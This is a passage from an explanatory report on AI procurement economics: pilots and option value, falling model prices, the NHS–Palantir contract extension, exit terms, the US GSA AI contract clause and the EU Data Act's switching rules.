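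Rough figures may be enough to compare two offers. B costs 5 million more than A at the start, so over five years B is cheaper if it saves at least 1.15 million a year. A reviewer who expects B to save between 1.5 million and 2.5 million a year can recommend it without knowing the exact amount. If the likely range is 0.5 million to 2 million, a trial might be worth paying for, because its result could change the decision.

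Reviewers also have a lot to examine. US agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of the increase came from changes in reporting, especially at NASA. Most uses were still in pilots or had not started, so reviewers could examine them before agencies came to depend on them.

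### Deals that never reach a reviewer

Life-cycle scoring can't help when there are no competing bids to score, and many free tools and small purchases never go through a formal tender. A lower price threshold for review would still exclude the free tools.

A better trigger for review is the buyer's intended use of the system. M-25-21 takes this approach, so its rules for high-impact AI can apply even to a free tool. Officials can apply those rules only if they know the tool is in use. Most agencies must list their AI uses every year, but an employee can start using a free chatbot in minutes, so the list may come too late.

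Before any AI tool, whatever its price, connects to government data or helps make decisions about people, agencies could ask who will check its results, what it will cost once any free period ends, and how the office would work without it. Most small purchases would need no further review. An office that wanted to use a free tool for benefit claims would need a full review, and an office that could not say who would check the results would have to wait.

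## When does buying in stages help?

A reviewer can question an estimate of running costs, but often nobody knows the true figure until people have used the system. A staged purchase is divided into steps, with a real choice to stop or change supplier between them. The buyer pays for a small first step, measures what the system costs to run and supervise, and then decides about the rest. The value to the buyer of deciding later, when it knows more, is called option value.

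### What a pilot is worth

In this invented example, all amounts are in millions. System X costs 2 to buy. Running it is equally likely to cost 6 or 30, depending on how much supervision it needs. The total for X will be 8 or 32, an average of 20. System Y is safer and costs 18 to buy and run. A buyer that has to commit now should choose Y.

A pilot of X costs 1 and reveals the running cost. If that cost is low, the buyer goes ahead with X and pays 9 in total. If it is high, the buyer chooses Y and pays 19 in total. The average total is 14, which is 4 less than buying Y at once. The pilot is worth buying at any price below 5.

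This saving depends on the buyer being able to drop X after the pilot. Suppose dropping it costs s, because staff have already built some of their work around it. The buyer pays s only if X proves expensive, which happens half the time, so the average cost is 14 + s/2.

| Cost of leaving the pilot (s) | If X proves expensive, the buyer | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | moves to Y | 14 |
| 4 | moves to Y | 16 |
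| 8 | moves to Y | 18 |
| 12 | moves to Y | 20 |
| 20 | stays with X | 21 |

The pilot is better than buying Y at once only when s is below 8. When s is between 8 and 14, the buyer would still leave X if it proved expensive, but would have done better to buy Y at the start. When s is above 14, the buyer stays with X even if it proves expensive. The pilot then doesn't change the buyer's choice and only adds 1 to the cost of committing to X, bringing the average to 21.

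A pilot can lose its value if it runs too long, because leaving becomes more expensive with use. If leaving costs 2 at the start and 1 more for each month of use, the cost reaches 8 after six months. The buyer has to learn what it needs to know before leaving becomes too expensive.

A pilot also helps less if the buyer is already fairly sure whether the running cost will be high. Even if leaving is free, the buyer should skip the pilot and buy X when the chance of a high running cost is below about 7%, and Y when it is above 90%.

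### Falling AI prices

Buyers can also gain by deciding later because AI is getting cheaper, though estimates of how fast vary widely. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token of the cheapest model able to reach a given test score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The figures exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so use many more tokens.

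The group's newer estimate measures the cost of reaching the score, whatever the number of tokens. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Costs fall fastest for new abilities, dropping about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Over a year, those rates would amount to falls of about 75-fold and 5-fold.

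Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also measured the cost of completing a test and found that it fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They say this is lower than Epoch AI's 2025 estimate because they counted the tokens each model used, studied a later period and included many more models. Counting tokens matters because a model with half the price per token costs twice as much per task if it uses four times as many tokens.

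Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied all the models on sale instead of only the cheapest and found that prices fell much more slowly. For a given level of capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. The price of any one model fell by only 7% a year. Suppliers mostly left the prices of existing models alone and released better ones at similar prices.

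An earlier version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also gave a result for the price per completed task. Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data included only one measurement of each model's token use, taken in the summer of 2026, and so could not show whether the price had risen or fallen. Zhu's data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's new data, so they can't be used to test Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate.

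The focus on only the cheapest models explains part of the gap. Among the more capable models in Zhu's data, the lowest price per token fell by 37% to 57% a year, depending on Zhu's cutoff for capability. A 13-fold fall is a drop of 92%. The remaining difference may come from token use, the choice of tests and the period covered.

The table applies each estimate to a hypothetical buyer that spends €1 million on a model in the first year and needs the same capability for three years. Except in the last row, the buyer moves to a newer, cheaper model each year with no switching costs.

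| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Three-year bill (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 median | 50-fold | 1.02 |
| Roodman | 13-fold | 1.08 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5-fold to 10-fold | 1.24 to 1.11 |
| Zhu, same capability | 40% | 1.96 |
| Zhu, same model | 7% | 2.79 |

If each move cost €300,000, the buyer should move once, after the first year, at any of these rates. Even at 40% a year, the first move would save about €640,000 in fees compared with keeping the old model, while a second would save only about €200,000. To match this plan, a supplier that wanted a three-year commitment at a fixed price would have to offer a discount of about 18% at Zhu's rate and 52% at Roodman's.

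Short commitments therefore suit a buyer whose task stays the same and who can move to newer models cheaply. Timing matters too, because prices fall in steps. Half of the fall Zhu measured came in two months of 2025, and the main estimate shows no fall in the first seven months of 2026. A right to leave at any time may be worth more than a yearly renewal date, which could come just before the release of a better model.

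A buyer that always wants the most capable model may see its bill rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running such models on their tests grew 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Falling prices also matter little when supervision is the main expense. In the large system of AI agents described earlier, model usage was about 7% of the total cost, so even a 13-fold fall in model prices would cut the total by only about 6%. That buyer would benefit from a pilot mainly by finding out what supervision costs.

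### Ways to divide a purchase

A pilot is the simplest form of staged purchase. A few staff use the system for a limited time, and the buyer makes no commitment to buy more. The supplier may charge very little, as with the one-dollar offers to US agencies, but the buyer must still pay to measure the results.

Under a contract with option years, the buyer commits to a first period and can extend it year by year, usually at prices set in the original contract. Setting these prices in advance prevents the supplier from raising them once the buyer depends on the system. But if market prices fall, the buyer can end up paying too much, so it should compare the contract prices with current offers before each extension.

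A break clause gives the buyer the right to end a longer contract at a set date. It offers much the same choice as an option year, but if the buyer does nothing, an option year lapses while a contract with a break clause continues. With a break clause, a busy organisation is therefore more likely to stay without having decided to.

Modular contracts split a purchase by component rather than by stage. A city might buy the model, the software that connects it to city records and the monitoring tools from three suppliers. It could then replace the model without replacing the monitoring tools. But the city needs staff who can make the parts work together, and when something fails, each supplier may blame another.

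The US Department of Defense can also pay for a prototype under an "other transaction" agreement, which is exempt from most ordinary purchasing rules. If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can give the same company a production contract without a new competition. Anthropic's $200 million defence agreement of 2025 was a prototype agreement.

Awarding the production contract to a prototype's supplier without a new competition saves a department from repeating a long tender after a successful trial. But suppliers then compete only before anyone has seen the prototypes work. If the department has paid for just one prototype, the cost of switching lets the supplier charge more for production. Paying for two costs more at first but keeps a rival available when the department negotiates the larger contract.

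### Palantir and the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) had a chance to leave its supplier Palantir in 2027 and decided not to. Palantir first supplied the NHS in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when it charged £1 for software to combine health data. That December, the NHS gave the company a two-year contract worth about £23 million.

In November 2023, NHS England awarded a Palantir-led group a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years for the Federated Data Platform. The platform connects data that NHS organisations hold in different places and formats. Staff can use it to schedule appointments or assess demand (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*).

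The £1 contract may have helped Palantir win the later work, because by 2023 it had worked with NHS data for more than three years. But Palantir had to compete for the new platform and may have had the best bid. The sequence of contracts alone can't show which explanation is right.

NHS England committed to its Palantir contract for three years from March 2024, with options to extend. Most news reports call the choice at the end of those three years a break clause. The government could have ended the contract in March 2027, but on 16 November 2026 health minister James Frith told Parliament that Palantir would stay until March 2029 (The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*). A tender for a new contract will start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the final destination" (UA.News' *Britain extends Palantir’s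 NHS contract until 2029*). He did not say whether Palantir could bid again.

The case for keeping Palantir is that hospitals already use its platform. Ministers concluded that removing the company would be "too disruptive", according to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*. A poor handover could delay operations or leave patients waiting to go home. NHS England says 139 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, were using the platform in June and 137 of them reported benefits. It also says one tool helped hospitals carry out 111,589 more procedures (HeadTopics' *Palantir Told to Clear NHS Benefit Claims for Federated Data Platform*).

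Palantir executive Louis Mosley said the software would deliver £150 million in benefits by the end of the decade, or £5 for every pound spent, according to The London Economic's *Ministers look to scrap Palantir's £330m NHS contract*. Those figures imply spending of only £30 million, so the forecast seems to count just part of the contract's £330 million cost.

A security executive at the software company Optro argues in TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS’s fragmented governance problem?* that a new supplier would also inherit the NHS's old computer systems and divided responsibility for data.

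Critics dispute the benefits. According to a Register article on SoylentNews, NHS England now says on its website that it cannot draw conclusions about cause and effect because it has not accounted for other influences. The Health Foundation, a think tank, compared hospitals that used Palantir's discharge tool with those that did not and found no noticeable improvement. That comparison is better evidence than the trusts' own reports, although it covers only one tool.

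Many trusts also make little use of the software. Of the 139 on the platform, 54 had not logged in to a set of apps that Palantir built for clinical problems, according to Democracy for Sale's *Ditch Palantir's £330m NHS contract, MPs and campaigners tell Burnham*. Another 46 had used only one of the eight apps in the data. If these trusts don't use the platform in other ways, removing it would disrupt them very little.

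The expected cost of the whole programme has risen to £1.1 billion, which is more than three times the value of Palantir's contract and exceeds the expected benefits of £808 million. But the NHS can't recover what it has already spent, so ministers should compare only the costs and benefits still to come.

Critics also say ministers had more time than they claimed. The Financial Times reported that the government's review found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Hegarty (2026), writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, says the contract requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends. If so, the NHS could have ended the contract in March 2027 and kept the service running until March 2029, the same date as under the extension.

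Ending the contract would have made Palantir's departure more certain, but the company might have put less effort into a service it was about to lose. Palantir says it will strengthen its support for the NHS over the next two years. Ministers may have judged that this support was worth the weaker bargaining position.

The NHS left its preparations late. An 18-month tender would have had to begin by September 2025 to finish by March 2027. The House of Commons health committee told the government to start assessing alternatives in July 2026, eight months before the end of the first period. The next deadline will also be tight. A tender that starts in July 2027 would finish around January 2029, leaving about two months to move every trust. One that starts in December 2027 would finish after the contract has ended, and the NHS may need the extra support anyway.

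Other British public bodies have left Palantir. According to the blogger europeanpowell, in *One end date is not an exit*, the housing ministry replaced the company's software and says it saved millions, and five East Midlands police forces ended a trial with the company. But the electricity grid operator reportedly said that its critical processes relied too heavily on Palantir for it to hold a competition.

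### What makes a stage real

A buyer should decide before a pilot what result would make it stop using the system. In the example, if leaving costs 2, continuing with X is cheaper only while its running cost is below 18. A buyer that writes this number down before the pilot will find it harder to excuse a bad result later.

The test for the NHS contract was much vaguer. Zubir Ahmed, then a junior health minister, said the government would consider using the break clause if other providers could do the job better, according to TechRadar's *'NHS users report that it is awful to use'*. To apply that test, someone would have had to measure what rivals could do. Imperial College London is evaluating the platform's effect on patients, but its final report isn't due until 2029, when the tender for the replacement should be finished or nearly finished. The National Audit Office, which examines public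 spending, will publish a review this winter, after the decision to extend.

The buyer also needs an alternative it can pay for. An agency that has set aside money only for X can't move to Y, whatever the pilot shows, so its average cost is 21, the same as if leaving were too expensive. The NHS had possible alternatives. The government admitted that some trusts already had tools that could do more than Palantir's platform. But the NHS would have needed money to test, expand and support those tools before the deadline to make them a real choice for other trusts.

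A pilot must also be large and realistic enough to reveal the later costs. Suppose the pilot of X is always right when the running cost is low, but half the time makes a high cost look low, perhaps because only enthusiastic volunteers take part. The average cost rises from 14 to 17.5, so the pilot saves just 0.5 compared with buying Y at once. If leaving X after the pilot costs more than 2, the pilot saves nothing.

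Small pilots usually miss rare failures. If a system makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a pilot of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of showing one. The buyer would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. A pilot on easy cases could be just as misleading, because the system may fail mostly on difficult ones. Ordinary staff should take part, and the pilot should include at least one model update so the buyer can see what retesting costs.

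Testing on difficult cases can put people at risk. A benefits office could reduce that risk by having staff decide each claim in the usual way while the AI system produces its own answer, which nobody acts on. Gartner recommended a similar overlap for Canada's Phoenix pay system. The overlap makes the pilot more expensive because staff must check the new system as well as do their usual work. In the example, the buyer could spend up to 5 on a pilot that always showed correctly whether running costs would be high, but only 1.5 on one that missed half the cases of high running costs.

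## Which contract terms keep leaving affordable?

A buyer with the right to stop using a system may still be unable to afford to leave it. In the earlier example of a buyer with 40 workflows and 500 trained staff, moving to a rival after two years cost €1,442,000. Terms agreed before signing can reduce that sum, but they have little effect on its largest item, the €500,000 of working time that staff lose while learning a new system.

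### A renewal price set at the start

Setting the renewal price in advance doesn't make leaving cheaper. Like option years, it protects a dependent buyer from a price rise, but the buyer can end up paying too much if market prices fall.

If the market price of a given capability falls by 40% a year, as Zhu estimated, a price fixed for two years ends up at about 2.8 times the market price. A price ceiling is safer because it prevents increases but lets the buyer negotiate a lower price.

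The contract also has to specify which models the ceiling covers. If the ceiling covers only one and the supplier withdraws that model after a year, the supplier can charge what it likes for the replacement. A percentage discount, like those GSA negotiated with OpenAI and Anthropic, can cover new models too, but it gives weaker protection because the supplier can raise the list price.

### Export of data and settings

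A right to export data reduces the cost of moving stored files and conversation histories. It can also reduce the cost of rebuilding workflows if it covers prompts, access rules and the links between documents. The buyer must still test everything on the new model.

A customised model is hard to move to another supplier. A buyer may own the changes a supplier made to customise the model, but those changes usually work only with the underlying model, which the supplier keeps. The buyer can use the same training examples to customise another model, so the contract should also give it the right to take them.

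The buyer should also test the export while the contract is running, because the right to export won't help if the buyer discovers a missing file after the supplier has deleted its copy.

### Help with the move

A transition clause requires the old supplier to keep the service running for a set period, answer the new supplier's questions and charge an agreed rate for the work. This reduces the risk of an interruption and saves the buyer's staff from working out undocumented connections. It doesn't cover certifying the new system or training people to use it.

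Without an agreed rate, the old supplier can charge a high price for this help, since the buyer can't get it elsewhere.

### Notice before a model changes

Advance notice gives the buyer time to test a replacement before the supplier withdraws the current model. The tests cost the same with or without notice, but with it the buyer is less likely to have to stop work or use an untested model. The notice period has to cover the time the buyer needs. Thirty days may be enough for an office chatbot, but not for a system that needs months of security certification.

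A buyer may also want the right to leave without penalty if the new model performs worse. Without that right, the buyer could get plenty of notice of the change and still have to pay for a model it can't use.

### Paying by use

Token-based pricing with no minimum spend makes leaving easier, because a buyer that stops using the service stops paying. In the example, this pricing would remove the €300,000 of unspent commitment and leave €1,142,000 of other switching costs.

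In return, the buyer takes on the risk of a larger bill. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff. Most each use €10 of tokens a month, but those who run AI agents each use €500.

| Staff running agents | Yearly bill (€) | Share of the bill from agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 357,600 | 34% |
| 100 | 828,000 | 72% |
| 200 | 1,416,000 | 85% |

If the company budgets for 100 people to run agents and 200 do, it will be €588,000 short, even though 90% of its staff still use only €10 a month. A flat fee of €35 per user per month would cost €840,000 in all three cases, though the supplier would probably limit heavy use.

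A spending cap protects the budget but doesn't reduce any switching cost. With a company-wide cap of €80,000 a month, the 200 heavy users would exhaust the money after about 20 days, and everyone would lose the service. A limit of €300 for each person who runs agents would keep the monthly bill at €78,000 and leave other staff unaffected. The company would also need a separate allowance for monitoring and retesting, so that heavy use doesn't consume the money for safety checks.

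### A second supplier kept in use

A buyer that gives some work to a second supplier has already certified an alternative and trained some staff to use it. The table adds the resulting savings to those from contract terms. Its figures are based on three assumptions: export rights halve the cost of rebuilding workflows, they cut the cost of moving data to €10,000, and a fifth of staff already use the second system.

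| Cost of leaving after two years (€) | No protection | Export rights and no minimum spend | Second supplier as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding workflows | 192,000 | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Moving stored data | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Certifying the rival system | 300,000 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Staff time lost while learning | 500,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| Hiring back lost skills | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
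| Unspent commitment | 300,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,442,000 | 1,006,000 | 606,000 |

If the rival would save the buyer €400,000 a year, the buyer would recover the cost of moving in 1.5 years with these protections, instead of 3.6 without them.

But certifying the second supplier costs €300,000 at the start, and retesting after four updates a year adds €100,000 annually. The total over three years is €600,000, which is more than the €400,000 that the second supplier takes off the cost of leaving.

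Keeping a second supplier ready is easier to justify if the first might suddenly become unavailable, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon. Suppose a buyer without an alternative would lose its system for six months, at a cost of €500,000 a month. A second supplier would save it €3.4 million, including what it saves on the cost of moving. The arrangement would be worth its price if the chance of such a loss within three years were above about 18%. Stronger bargaining power at renewal would lower that threshold.

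Some buyers can get part of this protection for less. A buyer of an open-source model can move to another host and keep its prompts. A buyer of a closed model can at least keep its own test questions and correct answers, and use them to test any rival model.

### Tillipman's proposals

Tillipman, who warned that the one-dollar offers would weaken agencies' bargaining power, proposes that contracts include a binding price for the period after the promotion. She also wants agencies to set limits on pilots and track how much they depend on each product. GSA, under her proposal, would require every OneGov supplier to publish its terms for the whole life of the product.

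Weeks before their offers ended, some agencies still did not know what they would pay next. A binding price would have helped them, but a price per token would still leave the total cost uncertain.

Contracts barely address the cost of rebuilding workflows when an agency leaves a product, but the agency could manage that cost by tracking its dependence. It could record how many workflows use the product and how long each would take to rebuild. In the example, 40 workflows at 60 hours each add up to 2,400 hours. If the agency checked the total every month, it could stop adding workflows before leaving became too expensive.

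Publishing contract terms would let agencies compare renewal prices before they accept a cheap trial. But in a market with few suppliers, seeing rivals' prices might lead each supplier to offer smaller discounts.

### The US government's standard clause

M-25-22, the White House memorandum on buying AI, asks agencies to protect themselves against lock-in, for example by making sure they can move data and models to another supplier. Such protections bind suppliers only once they are written into a contract. In March 2026, GSA proposed standard wording for AI contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001.

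GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required suppliers to use open, standard data formats and banned proprietary technology that would make the government dependent on a vendor. Agencies had to be able to export all their data, including conversation histories and uploaded documents, in a form that another system could use to rebuild the connections within that data. Suppliers also had to make a reasonable effort to offer access to a replacement model before withdrawing the old one, for 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one.

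The draft didn't limit renewal prices or require suppliers to help agencies move to another system, beyond providing the export tools. A supplier was liable for an agency's decommissioning costs only if the agency ended the contract because the AI had broken the draft's rules on truthfulness and political neutrality. The agency and supplier could also agree to change the export and notice terms for a particular order, so a supplier in a strong position could try to weaken them.

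GSA revised the draft in June and issued a final version on 28 September. The final version is a class deviation, a policy that lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA tenders, and officials may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. It generally excludes products with only incidental AI, much as OMB excludes contractors' incidental use of AI from M-25-22.

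Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes the final terms for leaving. Contractors must support the export and migration of government data in open or standard formats, and must avoid restrictions that would seriously hinder a move. They must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. When the contract ends, they must delete the government's data and any custom models, unless the contracting officer says otherwise.

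The notice period is less certain when the contractor resells another company's model. If the developer decides to withdraw the model, the contractor has five business days to tell the agency and must use its best efforts to provide access to the replacement. If the developer gives only 20 days' notice, the agency could have less than two weeks left. FedScoop reports that the contractor also has seven days to tell the agency about a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, so the agency may learn of it only afterward.

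The final clause applies when an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms. It caps the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. If the cap depends on the price paid, an agency that bought AI for a dollar could recover at most 25 cents, however much work its staff had built around the product.

### Did the clause threaten safety restrictions?

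The March draft combined exit rights with much broader government control over suppliers. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system for any lawful purpose during the contract. It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although suppliers wouldn't have to retrain their models. Irrevocable access protects an agency if a supplier withdraws its product, but the ban on refusals could remove safeguards.

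In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Lawfare, 2026), Tillipman fully supported exit rights. To her, real portability means an agency can recreate its essential data, relationships and workflows with another provider. But she thought the draft clause's ban on proprietary technology went too far because it dictated how suppliers built their products.

She also explained why the ban on refusals would be hard to apply. Some refusals come from a model's training and others from instructions and filters around it, and engineers can't always separate the two. A supplier may block medical questions because the model gives confident but wrong answers. Removing that block could make it harder to meet the draft's separate requirement for truthful output. The draft also didn't specify who would pay if an agency relied on a wrong answer.

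Four civil-society groups raised similar concerns. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) argued that the draft would force suppliers to produce answers regardless of risk and discourage responsible companies from working with the government. They also objected to strict limits on when a supplier's staff could look at government data. Those limits protect privacy, but they could prevent routine safety checks and make it harder to notice when a system starts to malfunction.

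In June, GSA narrowed the licence to cover only uses within the contract's scope and features the supplier sold commercially, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) also reported in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA had removed the licence for any lawful purpose.

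Lawyers disagreed about whether the June draft still banned refusals. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, said GSA had removed the ban. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, said it was still there. FedScoop and Legal 500 don't mention the ban in their summaries of the final clause, which suggests but doesn't prove that GSA dropped it.

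GSA said at a July listening session that it wanted to protect government data while speeding up the use of AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that, after issuing the final clause, GSA said it had tried to avoid duplicate compliance work, clarify suppliers' duties and make the terms more commercially workable.

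Most of the critics FedScoop quoted welcomed the changes. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries called the clause a significant improvement. He also praised the government's stronger right to suspend a model at any time, because AI tools can behave unexpectedly. EFF's Corynne McSherry still objected to the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", since officials could interpret that phrase very differently.

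### The EU's Data Act

Since 12 September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given customers of "data processing services", which include most cloud computing, a legal right to switch providers. A provider can require no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, and must keep the service running and give reasonable help during that time. If meeting the 30-day deadline is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months, but it must explain why. After the switching period, the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

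Until 12 January 2027, providers can charge customers for switching, but only enough to cover their costs. From that date, they can't charge for switching at all, including for moving data out. If a customer keeps using two services side by side, providers can still charge for transferring data between them, but only enough to cover their costs.

The Act's definition covers services that give customers on-demand network access to a shared, adjustable pool of computing resources, without naming AI models as a separate category. It probably includes chatbot subscriptions and models that customers reach over the internet, but not models that buyers run on their own computers. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from the ban on switching charges. Trial versions offered for a limited time and not for live use are exempt from all the switching rules, so a company could have weaker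 legal protection during a pilot, when it is building its first workflows.

The right to export covers a customer's inputs and outputs, including data that the customer's use of the service generates. It doesn't cover the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets, so a provider could refuse to hand over the model itself.

Removing the provider's switching fees may save AI buyers little. In the example, moving stored data accounts for €50,000 of the €1,442,000 total, and the provider's fees are only part of that €50,000. The Act also lets providers charge penalties for ending a contract early, so a buyer that has promised a minimum spend may still have to pay one if it leaves early.

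### What these protections cost

Better exit terms can raise a bid's opening price without raising the total cost. In the two-period model, a switching cost of 4 leads to an opening price of 6 and a later price of 14. If better terms reduce the switching cost to 1, the opening price rises to 9 and the later price falls to 11. The buyer pays 20 either way, but a buyer who compares only opening prices will think the protection costs 3.

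The buyer also gains some protection against cuts in monitoring. In the earlier case, it accepted a cut that cost it 3 because leaving would have cost 4. If leaving costs only 1, the buyer would lose less by leaving, so the supplier has good reason not to make the cut.

Some terms do add costs. Lawfare points out that special government restrictions may require separate systems, new controls and matching commitments from a contractor's own suppliers. Bidders include the cost of that work in their prices. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents companies that sell to the government, warned that burdensome rules could drive firms out of the market. It has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but a buyer loses bargaining power if fewer suppliers bid.

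Small suppliers may have the most trouble. Tillipman describes a company that sells a document tool built on Claude. The March draft would have made that company responsible for Anthropic's compliance, even if it couldn't check or control what Anthropic did. A false assurance to the government could lead to triple damages. Large companies can pay lawyers to manage such risks. If small ones can't, rules meant to prevent dependence on one supplier could leave agencies with fewer alternatives.

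The final clause reduces this burden by passing duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. PSC, a contractors' association, had asked for further changes to the June draft, including a phased start and lighter compliance work (PSC, 2026).

Keeping several suppliers interchangeable also means that staff have to avoid features only one of them offers. For example, one supplier's tool might save a company €200,000 a year but add €300,000 to the cost of leaving. Over three years, the tool would save €600,000, so the company should use it even if it is certain to leave at the end. If it expects to leave after one year, it should avoid the tool.

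### When one supplier is the better choice

A single supplier makes sense when the buyer could manage without the system for a while. A marketing team that drafts text with a chatbot can write without it for a week, so it has little reason to pay for a second certified product. A single supplier also makes sense for a short project if preparing for a cheaper exit would cost more than it could save before the project ends.

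Using one supplier can also be safer. A small hospital may have only enough specialist staff to test and monitor one model properly. If it divides those staff between two models, each gets less attention and the hospital has more connections to secure. It could instead use one model, keep its data and test cases in standard formats, and practise working without the system.

Depending on a supplier may be worthwhile if it is much better than its rivals and the buyer has counted the cost of leaving as part of the price. An office that can tolerate a month of slower work needs less protection than a military system that has to keep working through a dispute with its supplier.
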